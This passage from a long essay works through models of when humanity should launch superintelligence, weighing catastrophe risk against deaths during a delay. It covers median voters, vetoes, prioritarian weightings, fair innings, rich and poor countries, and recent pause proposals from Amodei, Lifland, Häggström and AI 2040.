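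Everyone has a single peak in the basic model, but an expected medical breakthrough can give some people two. Suppose a treatment arriving in ten years will cut death rates by 90%, but only for people who can afford it. The table shows three voters' chances of living to see a successful launch, with the usual 50% starting risk.

| Voter | Launch in 3 years | Launch in 10 years | Launch in 18 years |
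|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, cannot afford the treatment | 54% | 39% | 12% |
| Aged 60, cannot afford the treatment | 62% | 72% | 64% |
| Aged 72, can afford the treatment | 58.6% | 56.6% | 59.4% |

Two of the three prefer a launch in 3 years to one in 10, and two prefer 10 years to 18. But two also prefer 18 years to 3, so every date loses to another and the outcome depends on the order of the votes. This happens because the 72-year-old ranks the middle date last. Changes in the pace of safety research, or a disease that is most dangerous just after diagnosis, could produce the same kind of preference. These cases may be rare enough that a large electorate would still have a clear majority winner, but the theorem no longer guarantees one.

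### How old the median voter is

The world's median age is about 31. For a person of that age, with death rates raised to the world level and a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is nearly 22 years. But this median includes children, who cannot vote.

According to GeoRank, 24.7% of the world's people are under 15 and 10.2% are over 65. Those shares imply that roughly three in ten are under 18 and the median adult is about 42, eleven years older than the median person. The median adult's best delay is about 16.7 years. Excluding children from the vote therefore brings the launch forward by about five years, which harms the people with the most to gain from waiting. If adults over 42 were also 1.5 times as likely to vote as younger ones, the median voter would be about 47 and the delay would be 14.5 years.

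By coincidence, a vote of all the world's adults would choose a delay close to the total rule's, which is about 15 and a half years. An electorate in one country could choose quite differently. In Niger, 45.8% of people are under 15, compared with 11% in Japan (*Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*). People aged 65 and over make up 10% of the world's population but about 20% or more in some countries in East Asia, Europe and Northern America (PRB, *Highlights from the 2024 World Population Data Sheet*, 2024). The countries leading AI development have older populations than the world average, so even a fully democratic decision there would tend to choose too short a delay for the median person worldwide.

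Age is only a stand-in for a person's best delay. A 42-year-old who lives in a poor country or has heart failure may want an earlier launch than a healthy 55-year-old in a rich country. Finding the true median would require ranking people by their own best launch dates, which nobody has measured.

The answer also changes as the world's population ages. The median age in 1970 was 20.3, according to StatisticsTimes. At today's death rates, a person of that age would want to wait about 27 years, five years longer than the median person now. UN Geneva expects people aged 65 and over to outnumber those under 18 by the late 2070s, so a later generation facing the same risks would probably vote for a shorter delay.

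### Vetoes and consent

A simple majority may be too low a bar for a decision that could kill the minority. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) considers whether AI companies need informed consent of the kind that doctors ask of patients. He sees no workable way to apply it literally, because letting every person veto a project that affects everyone would amount to prohibiting it, and any weaker rule would expose some people without their agreement. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks the term "informed consent" is wrong for any arrangement that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

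In the timing model, if every living person could veto the launch, it would have to wait until the last person's best date. In the three-age example, that is the 30-year-old's best date, 24 years away. For the whole world, it would be the best date of the youngest and healthiest child, and if each newborn also received a veto, the launch would never happen. Under the earliest-date rule, anyone can instead veto further waiting, so the launch happens immediately. Neither veto produces a compromise, because the person with the most extreme best date decides.

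Häggström instead asks for collective democratic consent, through elections fought mainly on AI risk with a well-informed electorate, and says that neither such elections nor such an electorate exists at present. In *Full speed ahead!*, a later reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at "a solid majority of the world's population" and finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. The paper does omit it, but the charge of elitism seems harsh because the paper disclaims any policy recommendation.

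If two thirds of the world's adults had to agree to a launch, it would have to wait until two thirds of them had passed their best dates. The deciding voter would be about 33 and the delay nearly 21 years, four more than under a simple majority. This assumes that people vote for their self-interest as the model defines it, which Häggström doubts. He expects most people to refuse to accept a serious risk of dying soon for a chance of living to 1,000.

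### The objection that a gamble is scored like a killing

All of these delays end in a launch that might kill everyone. One of Bostrom's footnotes allows the catastrophe risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills, and a reader of his LessWrong post found a disturbing implication in this. In the launch-now-or-never model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then worth the same as the certainty that 97% of people die so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous. The reader argued that the gamble is even worse than that deal for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. On this view, only someone who is purely selfish or willing to kill the 97% should accept the gamble.

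The equivalence carries over to the fuller models, as the reader pointed out, so Bostrom's reply that the simple model leaves out distribution and much else doesn't remove the problem. The equivalence holds at any level of risk and for any rule that adds up expected life-years. In the world calculation above, a launch after 15 and a half years would carry a risk of nearly 10%. Under the total rule, it scores the same as a launch certain to kill about 700 million of the 7.1 billion present people still alive by then.

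Bostrom also suggested that there may be reasons to treat the two cases differently even if their consequences were equally good, partly because going out and killing a random part of the population differs from allowing technological progress to continue. This distinction is more convincing for a government that declines to ban AI than for the company that launches it. A company that launched a system it believed had a 10% chance of killing everyone would be actively imposing that risk on people who had not agreed to it. That may be less bad than deliberate mass killing but still impermissible.

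His other reason is that people who care about equal outcomes could prefer the gamble, because everyone shares the same fate. A lottery gives everyone the same chance beforehand but leaves some people dead and others with 1,400 years of life. It is hard to give this reason much weight, because the equal outcome could be that everyone dies.

A better defence of the gamble is that each person might accept it for their own sake, as a heart patient accepts surgery, without anyone being sacrificed for anyone else. But a lottery with equal odds would pass the same test, so the defence shows at most that a gamble can be in everyone's interest. It also depends on the launch date suiting everyone, as it does when people are identical but not when their ages differ. In the three-age group, launching after 11.8 years gives each member a better chance than launching today, but a 90-year-old added to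 the group would see their chance fall from 50% to about 8%. That person would lose most of their chance to improve the odds of younger people. Launching immediately would avoid this, but it would expose a 30-year-old to a 50% risk that waiting could have cut to 14%. The total rule treats either exchange as fair whenever the resulting sum is higher.

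## Giving extra weight to people who are worse off

The total rule gives an extra year of life the same value no matter who receives it. *Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose Ana will die at 40 and Ben at 80, and one course of treatment could give either Ana ten more years or Ben twelve. Under the total rule, Ben should get the treatment. A prioritarian who counted each of Ana's extra years twice would give it to Ana, because her ten years would count as 20 against Ben's 12.

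This weighting is separate from the idea that an extra year is worth less to a person who already has many. Bostrom explains the difference with a hundred-dollar bill, which would usually benefit a poor person more than a rich one. But even if the rich person would benefit just as much, perhaps because they are out of cash and need a taxi, a prioritarian would rather give it to the poor person.

The two effects multiply. On Bostrom's curve, an extra year is worth about 1.4 times as much to someone with ten years left as to someone with 40. If a planner also gave double weight to benefits for the person with ten years left, that year would count about 2.9 times as much.

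### Why priority might favour an earlier launch

Bostrom thinks the best delay is probably shorter for a prioritarian than for someone who weights everyone equally, both because people who are worse off have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and because the old and sick are less able to wait for better odds.

The second reason is the stronger one in the timing model, but it doesn't apply to everyone who is badly off. A healthy 30-year-old living in poverty can wait almost as long as a rich one. Poverty gives them a reason to hurry only if they are also impatient for a better life.

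The argument is slightly weaker if old people care about others. Giving extra weight to their interests also gives extra weight to their concern for their grandchildren, who would do better with a later launch. Bostrom mentions this effect but considers it very small.

The argument also needs a way to decide who is worse off. An 80-year-old has fewer years ahead than a 30-year-old but has already had a longer life.

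### Four measures of disadvantage

Bostrom considers four ways the length of a life could affect how fortunate someone is. The table applies them to the earlier group of equal numbers of people aged 30, 50 and 70, with a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly safety progress. As an illustration, someone with half as many years gets twice the weight under the first three measures.

| A person is better off if they have | Weights at ages 30, 50 and 70 | Best delay for the group |
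|---|---|---|
| (No extra weight for anyone) | 1, 1, 1 | 11.8 years |
| More years remaining | 1, 1.6, 3.2 | 9.4 years |
| More years already lived | 2.3, 1.4, 1 | 14.1 years |
| A longer total lifespan | 1.07, 1.05, 1 | 12 years |
| Reached about 70 | Only years before 70 count | 27 years |

Counting *years remaining* supports Bostrom's conclusion. Old people then count as worse off because they will soon fall ill and die, so their interests get more weight and the best launch date moves earlier. However strong this priority is, the best delay for this group cannot drop below 6.7 years, the best delay for the 70-year-olds.

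Counting *years already lived* has the opposite effect, because the young have lived the least. Bostrom points out that this need not make the overall delay longer, since the sick and the miserable are also badly off. Giving them extra weight could still bring the launch forward.

*Total lifespan* is the age at which someone would die without superintelligence. It has little effect here because it is similar for all three groups. On the example schedule of death rates, the 30-year-olds would die at 81 on average, the 50-year-olds at 82 and the 70-year-olds at 86. The average is highest for the 70-year-olds because their group excludes everyone who died before 70.

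Bostrom reaches a different ranking for rich countries because he expects medicine to keep improving. Young people would benefit from decades of progress, so he thinks total lifespans are longest for them and the very oldest, and shortest for people around 80. This ranking would reduce the weight given to young people's interests and favour an earlier launch.

He gives no calculation, and the low point at 80 is hard to reproduce. If death rates fell by 2% a year, people who are now about 60 would have the shortest total lifespans on the example schedule. Death rates would have to fall by about 6% a year to move the low point to 80. If they fell by less than about 1.3% a year, a 30-year-old could expect a shorter total lifespan than a 70-year-old, and the weighting would favour the young. The total-lifespan measure therefore gives only weak support for an earlier launch.

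A breakthrough in life extension would change this. If one arrived in 20 years without superintelligence, people who died before then would have far shorter lives than those who survived to benefit. Bostrom notes that the interests of the shorter-lived people would then get more weight, and they mostly want an early launch.

Bostrom calls the last measure the "full cup". By this measure, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer makes a person no better off. Old people have therefore already had the years that matter, while an early launch could deprive young people of them. On the example schedule, a 30-year-old has an 80% chance of reaching 70 anyway. An immediate, successful launch would add only about 1.6 years to their expected life before 70, and a failed one would take away nearly 38. If launching now and never launching were the only options, they should refuse a launch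 with more than a 4% risk of failure.

The 27-year delay in the table is best for the 30-year-olds. The 50-year-olds would prefer no launch before they turned 70, and after that they would have nothing at stake. Bostrom's own version is less strict because it still counts improvements in quality of life, which would shorten the delay.

### Two patients with the same fatal condition

To argue against counting years already lived, Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each at 30. Only one dose is available of a therapy that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely from having lived fewer years. Their claims seem equal to him, or perhaps the 20-year-old's is stronger.

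The 10-year-old gets priority if we count years already lived, while the 20-year-old gets priority if we count years remaining, because they have ten left instead of 20. Neither gets priority under total lifespan or the full-cup account, since both would die at 30.

Bostrom's judgment about the case is reasonable, but the example has two weaknesses. First, anyone who leans towards treating the 20-year-old may be assuming that another dose could become available while the 10-year-old waits. That would be a reason to treat the more urgent patient even if neither were worse off.

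The example also holds the age of death constant, whereas a failed launch that killed everyone on the same day would kill some people at 10 and others at 80. Even someone who agrees with Bostrom about the two patients could therefore think that the launch harmed the 10-year-olds more, because their whole lives were shorter.

Bostrom sets people's weights by how their lives would go without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead look at how their lives actually turn out, including the lives that a failed launch cuts short. If doubling a person's total lifespan counts the same whether it goes from 40 to 80 years or from 80 to 160, the best delay for the three-age group rises from 11.8 years to about 12.6. The change is small, but it shows that giving priority to the worse off can favour a later launch even when total lifespan is what matters.

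### The fair innings argument

Bioethicists have long debated similar choices about scarce treatments. In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) imagines a 70-year-old widower and a 40-year-old mother of three competing for one place on a dialysis programme. He first presents an argument against using age at all. On this argument, people have the rest of their lives to lose whether they are 17 or 70, and those who want to go on living value that time equally. Cutting any of their lives short is the same injustice.

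He then considers the *fair innings argument*, named after a batter's turn in cricket. On this view, a fair share of life is about 70 years. Someone who dies sooner has missed out on it, and any years beyond 70 are a bonus. Everyone should have an equal chance of reaching 70, but when doctors cannot save everybody, they should save people under 70 first.

Harris warns that the threshold for a fair innings could slide towards zero. A 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old for dialysis could say that 40 years is already a fairer innings than 30. Harris considers the reply that if most people need seven minutes to run a mile, a runner given four has no fairer a chance than one given three. The comparison only partly works, because people also value the extra years, even when they fall short of a full life. He ends by limiting the argument to clear cases, such as a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old,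 and to situations where someone must die.

Holm (2024), in *The Contested Value of Life*, reports that Harris later rejected the fair innings argument completely and argued for ignoring age. Ignoring age would hardly change the launch date. If the only aim were for as many people as possible to live to see a successful launch, the best delay for the three-age group would be about 11.6 years, compared with 11.8 under the total rule.

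The economist Alan Williams put the argument in a form that health planners could calculate. Williams (1997) argues in *Intergenerational Equity* that people who miss a normal span of healthy life have been cheated, and that those who exceed it are "living on borrowed time". He counts the quality of a person's whole life as well as its length, so a 70-year-old who has been ill since childhood may not have had a fair innings. He accepts that this puts old people at a greater disadvantage than maximising health would. *One and done?* quotes him calling for "self-restraint by us elderly", particularly those who had enjoyed good health.

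People's reactions to fair innings depend on how researchers ask about it. According to *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives*, studies using hypothetical choices found that fair innings matched people's preferences better than giving priority to the most severely ill or using *proportional shortfall*, which is based on the share of their remaining healthy life that people stand to lose. In *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, however, members of the public who discussed the issue together strongly rejected fair innings as arbitrary and unfair.

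Under proportional shortfall, the young and the old have equally strong complaints about a failed launch, because everyone would lose all of their remaining life.

Official advice on rationing scarce intensive care also differed on age. *Systemising triage* found that Australian and New Zealand guidelines favoured younger patients when clinical priority was similar, while the Spanish health ministry rejected this as a violation of equal human dignity. One defence of favouring the young is that every old person was once young and would have had priority then.

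This defence works for a permanent hospital rule but not for a single launch. An 80-year-old today never had priority in an earlier launch, and will not get another chance if this one comes too late. According to *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health* (Brauer, 2008), the philosopher Norman Daniels thinks that fairness between age groups can allow unequal treatment at different stages of life, but fairness between people born at different times requires roughly equal benefits. A launch date affects people differently depending on when they were born, so his reason for rationing by age would not justify making today's old people wait.

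*Is Public Health Environmentally Sustainable?* cites work showing that, in their standard forms, all the common principles of fair distribution give younger life priority over older life, other things equal. Bostrom's argument only seems to contradict this, because other things are not equal in the case he considers. Old people have less time left, and a successful launch would give them as many extra years as it gives the young.

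### Whether 70 years would still be enough

Fair innings and the full-cup account both use 70 as a threshold, but for different reasons. Bostrom notes that fair innings compares people with one another, so if a normal human life became 500 years, the fair share would presumably rise with it. On the full-cup account, a person gains little from living past 70, however long others live.

He rejects the full-cup account because he thinks it confuses age with the frailty, pain and loneliness that often come with it. He sees no reason why people's lives should lose value at 70 if a launch restored their health and kept their friends alive. Many old people seem to want to go on living even now, judging by the hospital patients over 80 who refused to give up much time for better health.

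A healthy 80-year-old with centuries ahead could start new projects or a second career, so it is hard to see why further life would be worthless to them just because they had completed the usual stages of life. This is a problem for anyone who defends the account by appealing to those stages instead of frailty. Harris describes a full life partly as one that passes through all of them, and good health doesn't make them take longer.

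MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, makes a different case against longer lives: he sees no reason to think a society is better if the same amount of human life is divided among fewer people who live longer. That may be a good argument against public spending on longevity, but it depends on treating future people as replacements for those alive now. On the person-affecting view, a child born in 2060 does not make up for the death of today's 80-year-old.

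The fair innings principle holds up better, but it becomes unclear how many years count as a fair share. By today's standard, an 80-year-old has had a fair share and should let the young wait for a safer launch. If the standard is the 1,400 years that a successful launch would bring, neither an 80-year-old nor a 30-year-old has had even 6% of a normal life, so being younger gives the 30-year-old little extra claim. Today's standard seems more appropriate while nobody knows whether the launch will succeed.

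### Do people in poor countries have fewer years left?

Bostrom also applies his argument to people in poor countries. He anticipates the objection that poor countries have younger populations, who might therefore have more years left and prefer a later launch. He replies that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap narrows when remaining years are averaged over each country's population, but he says people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average.

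He gives no figures and cites only two demographic papers. Sanderson and Scherbov (2005) found that average remaining lifetimes can rise as populations age. Wrigley-Field and Feehan (2022) found that when a population's size and death rates stay constant, the people alive at any moment have a longer average lifespan than a newborn can expect, because long-lived people are around for more of the time. Neither result implies that people in rich countries have more years left.

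A rough calculation for two imaginary countries suggests that Bostrom's claim is wrong for the youngest countries. In the poor country, about one child in nine dies before the age of five, and everyone older has the death rate of someone 12 years older on the example schedule. Life expectancy at birth is about 61. In the rich country, everyone has the death rate of someone five years younger on the schedule, and life expectancy is about 85.

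If neither population were growing, the average person would have about 36 years left in the poor country and 44 in the rich one, as Bostrom says. But if 46% of the poor country's population were under 15, as in Niger, the average person there would have about 48 years left. The poor country's average exceeds the rich one's once about 38% of its population is under 15. People in real rich countries often have fewer years left on average than people in the imaginary one because their populations are older. If 11% of the imaginary rich country's population were under 15, as in Japan, its average would be under 40. A proper test would combine the United Nations life table for each country with the actual ages of its population, but differences this large are unlikely to disappear.

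Bostrom's claim holds when we compare people of the same age. A 30-year-old would die at about 69 in the poor country and 86 in the rich one. A 50-year-old in the poor country should also want an earlier launch, after about 10 years instead of the 15 that suit a 50-year-old on the example schedule.

The country totals give the opposite result. If treatment followed immediately, the total rule would give a delay of about 18.5 years for the poor country and 14 for the rich one. People in the poor country are clearly worse off in total lifespan, but giving all of them extra weight would lengthen the delay, because so many of them are children.

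### When treatment would reach them

These figures assume that everyone receives treatment on the day of a successful launch. Bostrom says that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but sets that question aside. Readers of his LessWrong post listed several ways poor people could miss out, including the exclusion of whole countries. One commenter thought that even mostly selfish rich people would help the poor if it cost them almost nothing. Another replied that powerful people may also want to dominate others, a desire that cheap medicine wouldn't change.

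Nobody has good evidence about how widely such treatments would spread. The best delay for poor people depends on whether they would get the treatments late or not at all. Late treatment is a reason to launch sooner, as the earlier results on treatment lags showed, but doubt about ever being treated is a reason to wait. On the example schedule, a 50-year-old who was certain of immediate treatment should want a launch after 15 years. With a 10% chance of treatment, and an ordinary remaining life without it, the best delay would be just under 16 years, and with a 1% chance it would be 20. Someone with no chance of treatment should never want a launch unless it improved their life in other ways, because they would otherwise bear its risk without any benefit.

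A long lag would do the most harm to the old people in poor countries whom the prioritarian argument is supposed to help. If a launch today succeeded but treatment took 20 years to arrive, about 88% of the imaginary poor country's population would survive the lag. A 60-year-old there would have only a 28% chance, compared with 64% for a 60-year-old on the example schedule. Cutting the lag to ten years would raise that 28% chance to 69%. An earlier launch could also bring treatment forward by ten years, but it would expose everyone to a higher risk of catastrophe.

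## Which living groups would gain from a pause

A pause can help someone even if it ends years after their ideal launch date. For a 70-year-old facing a 50% catastrophe risk, with safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay is 6.7 years, which gives them a 63% chance of living to see a successful launch. A 12-year delay still gives them a 56% chance, compared with 50% if the launch is today.

The *longest acceptable delay* is the longest wait that a person would still prefer to an immediate launch. As the delay grows, the person's expected remaining years rise to a peak at the best delay, then fall, returning to their immediate-launch level at the longest acceptable delay. The table gives the longest acceptable delay for the example schedule of death rates, with 10% yearly safety progress and every year of life counted equally.

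| Age now | Starting risk 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 years | 42 years | 54 years | 64 years |
| 50 | 14 years | 21 years | 34 years | 43 years |
| 70 | None | 3 years | 15 years | 24 years |
| 80 | None | None | 6 years | 15 years |
| 90 | None | None | None | 7 years |

In the 50% column, everyone who can gain from a pause reaches their limit between the ages of 84 and 86. An immediate launch gives them a 50% chance of survival. A very long delay removes nearly all of the catastrophe risk, so it remains better than launching immediately until their chance of living through the wait drops to about 50%.

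The longest pause that could benefit someone is much shorter when the starting risk is low. At a starting risk of 10%, no pause would benefit a 70-year-old, because their tolerable risk is 15%. A 30-year-old could gain from a pause of up to 34 years at the same risk.

Far more people would gain from a given pause than would consider its length ideal. If the starting risk is 50%, a 15-year pause is ideal only for people of about 50, but it leaves nearly everyone under 70 better off than an immediate launch. Raising death rates to the world average lowers that cutoff to about 66, and roughly nine in ten people still gain. Discounting the future at 3% and doubling the quality of life after launch hardly change the limits in the 50% column, which become 50 years at age 30 and just under six years at age 80.

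### An extra year or two

Most of these limits are far longer than the slowdowns AI companies have discussed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, but not to halt technical progress. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend). In the timing model, a slowdown and a complete stop have the same effect if they delay the launch equally and remove the same amount of risk.

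Amodei also knows what delay can cost. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. This figure is illustrative, but it is in the middle of the 10–30% range that the AI Futures Project gives for human extinction caused by AI, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. An 80-year-old has nearly a 5% chance of dying during a one-year delay, and would then miss a launch that had an 80% chance of going well. The delay must therefore cut the risk by about four percentage points, to 16%, to leave them no worse off.

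The next table gives the cut needed at other ages and for other delays, in percentage points.

| Delay | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 70 | Age 80 | Age 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | None | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 months | None | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 1 year | None | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 years | None | 0.5 | 3.4 | 8.6 | Impossible |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 3.9 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

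"Impossible" means the person would lose even if the delay made the launch perfectly safe. A 90-year-old has a 78% chance of surviving two years, which is lower than the 80% chance of surviving a launch today.

The necessary cut in risk also depends on how large the risk is today. If it were 10%, a one-year delay would have to cut it by 4.5 points, or nearly half, for the 80-year-old to gain. If it were 30%, a cut of 3.5 points, or less than an eighth, would be enough.

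Whether an extra year helps old people therefore depends on how much it reduces the risk. If a year of research halved a 20% risk, everyone under about 90 would gain. If halving it took two years, the cutoff would be about 82, and if a year removed only a tenth of the risk, the cutoff would be 72.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disputes Amodei's optimism. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and he expects it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small.

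The two views are partly compatible. In Gan's model of the same group's judgments, a 12-month pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, a large reduction that still leaves a terrible risk. A pause that achieved this would benefit people of every age in the table. Even a patient with 14 months left on average would benefit if treatment followed immediately after the launch.

### Later proposals with stated lengths

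In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again argued for slowing down but called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, and Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

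The resulting delay to superintelligence would differ from the length of each wait, because each wait applies to one step of development and other work continues. Using a forecasting model, Lifland estimates that if companies applied the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. A 60-to-90-day wait would postpone it by three and a half to five months. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. These estimates are all medians of wide distributions.

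A four-week pause is too short to harm anyone much. If the risk from AI is 20%, the pause would have to lower it by 0.3 percentage points for an 80-year-old to break even. Research that removed half of the risk each year would lower it by about one point in four weeks, while research that removed 10% a year would lower it by less than 0.2 points.

Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day offer is so inadequate it nearly leaves him speechless. His complaint is fair for young and middle-aged people, whose interests would justify a wait of years. For a 90-year-old facing a 20% risk, a few months may be the longest wait that any plausible research could justify.

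Anthropic says the training delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is evidence that a company can use a delay productively, but nobody has worked out how much those fixes lowered the risk of a catastrophe.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a much longer delay. Its scenario, which is not meant as a prediction, has the US and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes only the first part of this plan, a pause in development for "a couple of years". According to ITmedia, the two countries agree to stop developing new models in 2029, AI then stays at the level of top human experts for most of the 2030s, and superintelligence follows once researchers can verify that it is safe.

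At a 20% risk, a ten-year delay would leave anyone older than about 66 at its start worse off, however safe the eventual launch. With safety progress of 10% a year, the delay would benefit people under about 62. At a 50% risk, it would benefit people under about 75. If the delay began in 2030, these age cutoffs would be about four years lower today.

These dividing ages are based on today's death rates, but medicine would probably improve in a decade when expert-level AI is doing much of the world's work. If better medicine halved death rates throughout the delay, every dividing age would rise by eight years, because death rates in the example schedule double every eight years. A 70-year-old would then have about the same chance of surviving the delay as a 62-year-old has at today's rates.

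Some proposed pauses have no fixed length. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House bill would suspend advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the legislation in January.

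At a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, a 70-year-old would gain from that suspension only if it postponed the launch by less than three years, while a 30-year-old could gain even if it lasted four decades. But the legislation would also ban superintelligence permanently. If the ban held, nobody would ever receive the medicine, and the choice would again be between launching now and never launching. When success means 1,400 years of life and every year counts equally, a permanent ban is in a person's own interest only if the risk is above 95%.

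### What each group would have to believe

People who prefer an earlier launch than others do can still gain from a pause. An 80-year-old who wants a launch in three years, for example, gains from a two-year pause.

Rearranging the earlier launch rule gives the rate of safety progress at which a person gains from at least a short pause:

r > [h × (1 − P) − m₁] / P

The table converts this into the share of the remaining risk that research must remove each year. The figures for the two groups with an illness assume a constant death rate and treatment on the day of a successful launch.

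| Group | Starting risk 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30 | Any | Any | Any |
| Age 50 | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Age 70 | 16% | 7% | 1.8% |
| Age 80 | 34% | 17% | 4.5% |
| Age 90 | 64% | 36% | 11% |
| Ill, five years left on average | 83% | 55% | 18% |
| Ill, one year left on average | Over 99.9% | 98% | 63% |

Young adults can gain from a pause even if research reduces the risk slowly. If research removed only 1% of a 50% risk each year, a 30-year-old would gain from any pause of up to 46 years. Young adults have more reason to object if they discount the future and expect a much better life after launch. If a 30-year-old discounts at 3%, expects quality of life to double after launch, and research removes 10% of the risk each year, they gain from a pause only if the risk is above 11%.

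A short pause would benefit people of about 50 on almost any view that takes the danger seriously. If the risk is 20%, research has to remove only about 1% of it a year for them to gain, though people in their sixties need three to seven times that rate. The longest pause worthwhile for a 50-year-old is 14 years at a 10% risk and 21 years at 20%, so a generation-long moratorium could leave someone that age worse off.

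People over 80 gain from a pause if they believe the risk is high or safety research is fast. For an 80-year-old to gain, research must remove only 4.5% of the remaining risk each year if the risk starts at 50%, but 17% if it starts at 20%. If research halved the remaining risk every year, an 80-year-old facing a 20% risk would do best with a pause of about 18 months and would still gain from one of up to three years and nine months. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that research removes a tenth of it each year should oppose any pause from about age 65.

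A seriously ill person who would survive the treatment lag gains from a pause only if research reduces the risk quickly, and the required rate rises steeply as their remaining time shrinks. At a 50% risk, someone with five years left gains if research removes more than 18% of the risk a year, while someone with one year left gains only if it removes more than 63%. A person who would die during the lag gains from a pause even if it makes the launch no safer.

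People whose lives are poor or painful, but not short, gain from a pause in nearly the same circumstances as others their age, unless they are impatient for relief. For example, a healthy 30-year-old with a 3% discount rate who faces a 20% risk, and whose life would be twice as good after launch, gains from a pause if safety progress is above 4.5% a year. That threshold rises to 10% if life after launch would be ten times as good, and to 18% if their present life is worse than nothing and half as bad as life after launch would be good.

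At a 50% risk, even that last person needs progress of only about 6% a year. Poor people have a stronger reason to hurry if poverty raises their death rate as well as making their lives worse.

### Pauses that make nothing safer

If research makes no progress during a pause, some people may die waiting, and the launch will be just as risky for those who survive. A ten-year pause of this kind would lower the chance of living to see a successful launch from 50% to 23% for an 80-year-old, 36% for a 70-year-old, and 47% for a 50-year-old.

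If we count years of life instead of chances, the one exception is people under about 40. They gain slightly from postponing a 50% risk, because they are very likely to live through the next year and can take the gamble afterwards. Such a pause could add at most about three years to a 30-year-old's life expectancy of 700 years.

More people would gain from a pause that made nothing safer if they discounted the future and didn't expect a better life after launch. At a 3% discount rate and a 20% risk, anyone under about 60 would gain from a short pause of this kind, because it would protect the years they care about most. If life after launch were twice as good, everyone would prefer an immediate launch to such a pause.

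Bostrom lists many ways a badly managed pause could increase the danger. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or to covert military programmes. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to stop when stopping would help. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and he notes that calls for a pause might also do good, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

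He also warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. Old people have the most to lose if a pause lasts longer than planned. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, a 70-year-old gains from a one-year pause but loses if it lasts more than three years. The difference would be very small for a 30-year-old.

The best time for a pause may be after developers have the finished system. Bostrom lets a decision-maker choose both how quickly to reach AGI and how long to wait before launching it. In many of his scenarios, the best choice is to reach AGI sooner than expected, partly because he assumes that research removes risk fastest once people can study the real system. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

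In Bostrom's scenario in which AGI is available immediately, a 20% risk would fall to about 14% in the first 0.3 years of a pause, and everyone under about 98 would gain from waiting that long. After 1.3 years the risk would be just over 10%, and a pause of that length would benefit people under about 86. Nobody knows whether research would speed up this much. If it did, a well-timed pause of a few months would benefit almost everyone alive who was not already close to death.

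A pause could also help by showing how dangerous a system is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, and a year of tests would reveal which without making the system any safer. An 80-year-old could then support a launch after one year if the risk was 5%, or wait nearly eight years in total if it was 95%, while research reduced the risk by 10% a year. They would then have a 61% chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 50% if the system launched today.

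The gain depends on whether later research can reduce the risk. If the risk could never fall below 95%, the 80-year-old would still do better to launch than to live out an ordinary lifespan, so the tests would not change the decision and the year would be wasted. Bostrom makes the related point that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### Who has reason to speed AI up

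An individual can also ask whether to help bring AGI forward. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum post also titled "Immortality or death by AGI", uses a simulation starting in 2023 to examine this question. The writer, an American born in 2001, combined official death rates with a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions. The forecast's median date for AGI was 2034. The writer used their own rough estimates of the chances that AGI would be safe and that it would lead to a cure for ageing.

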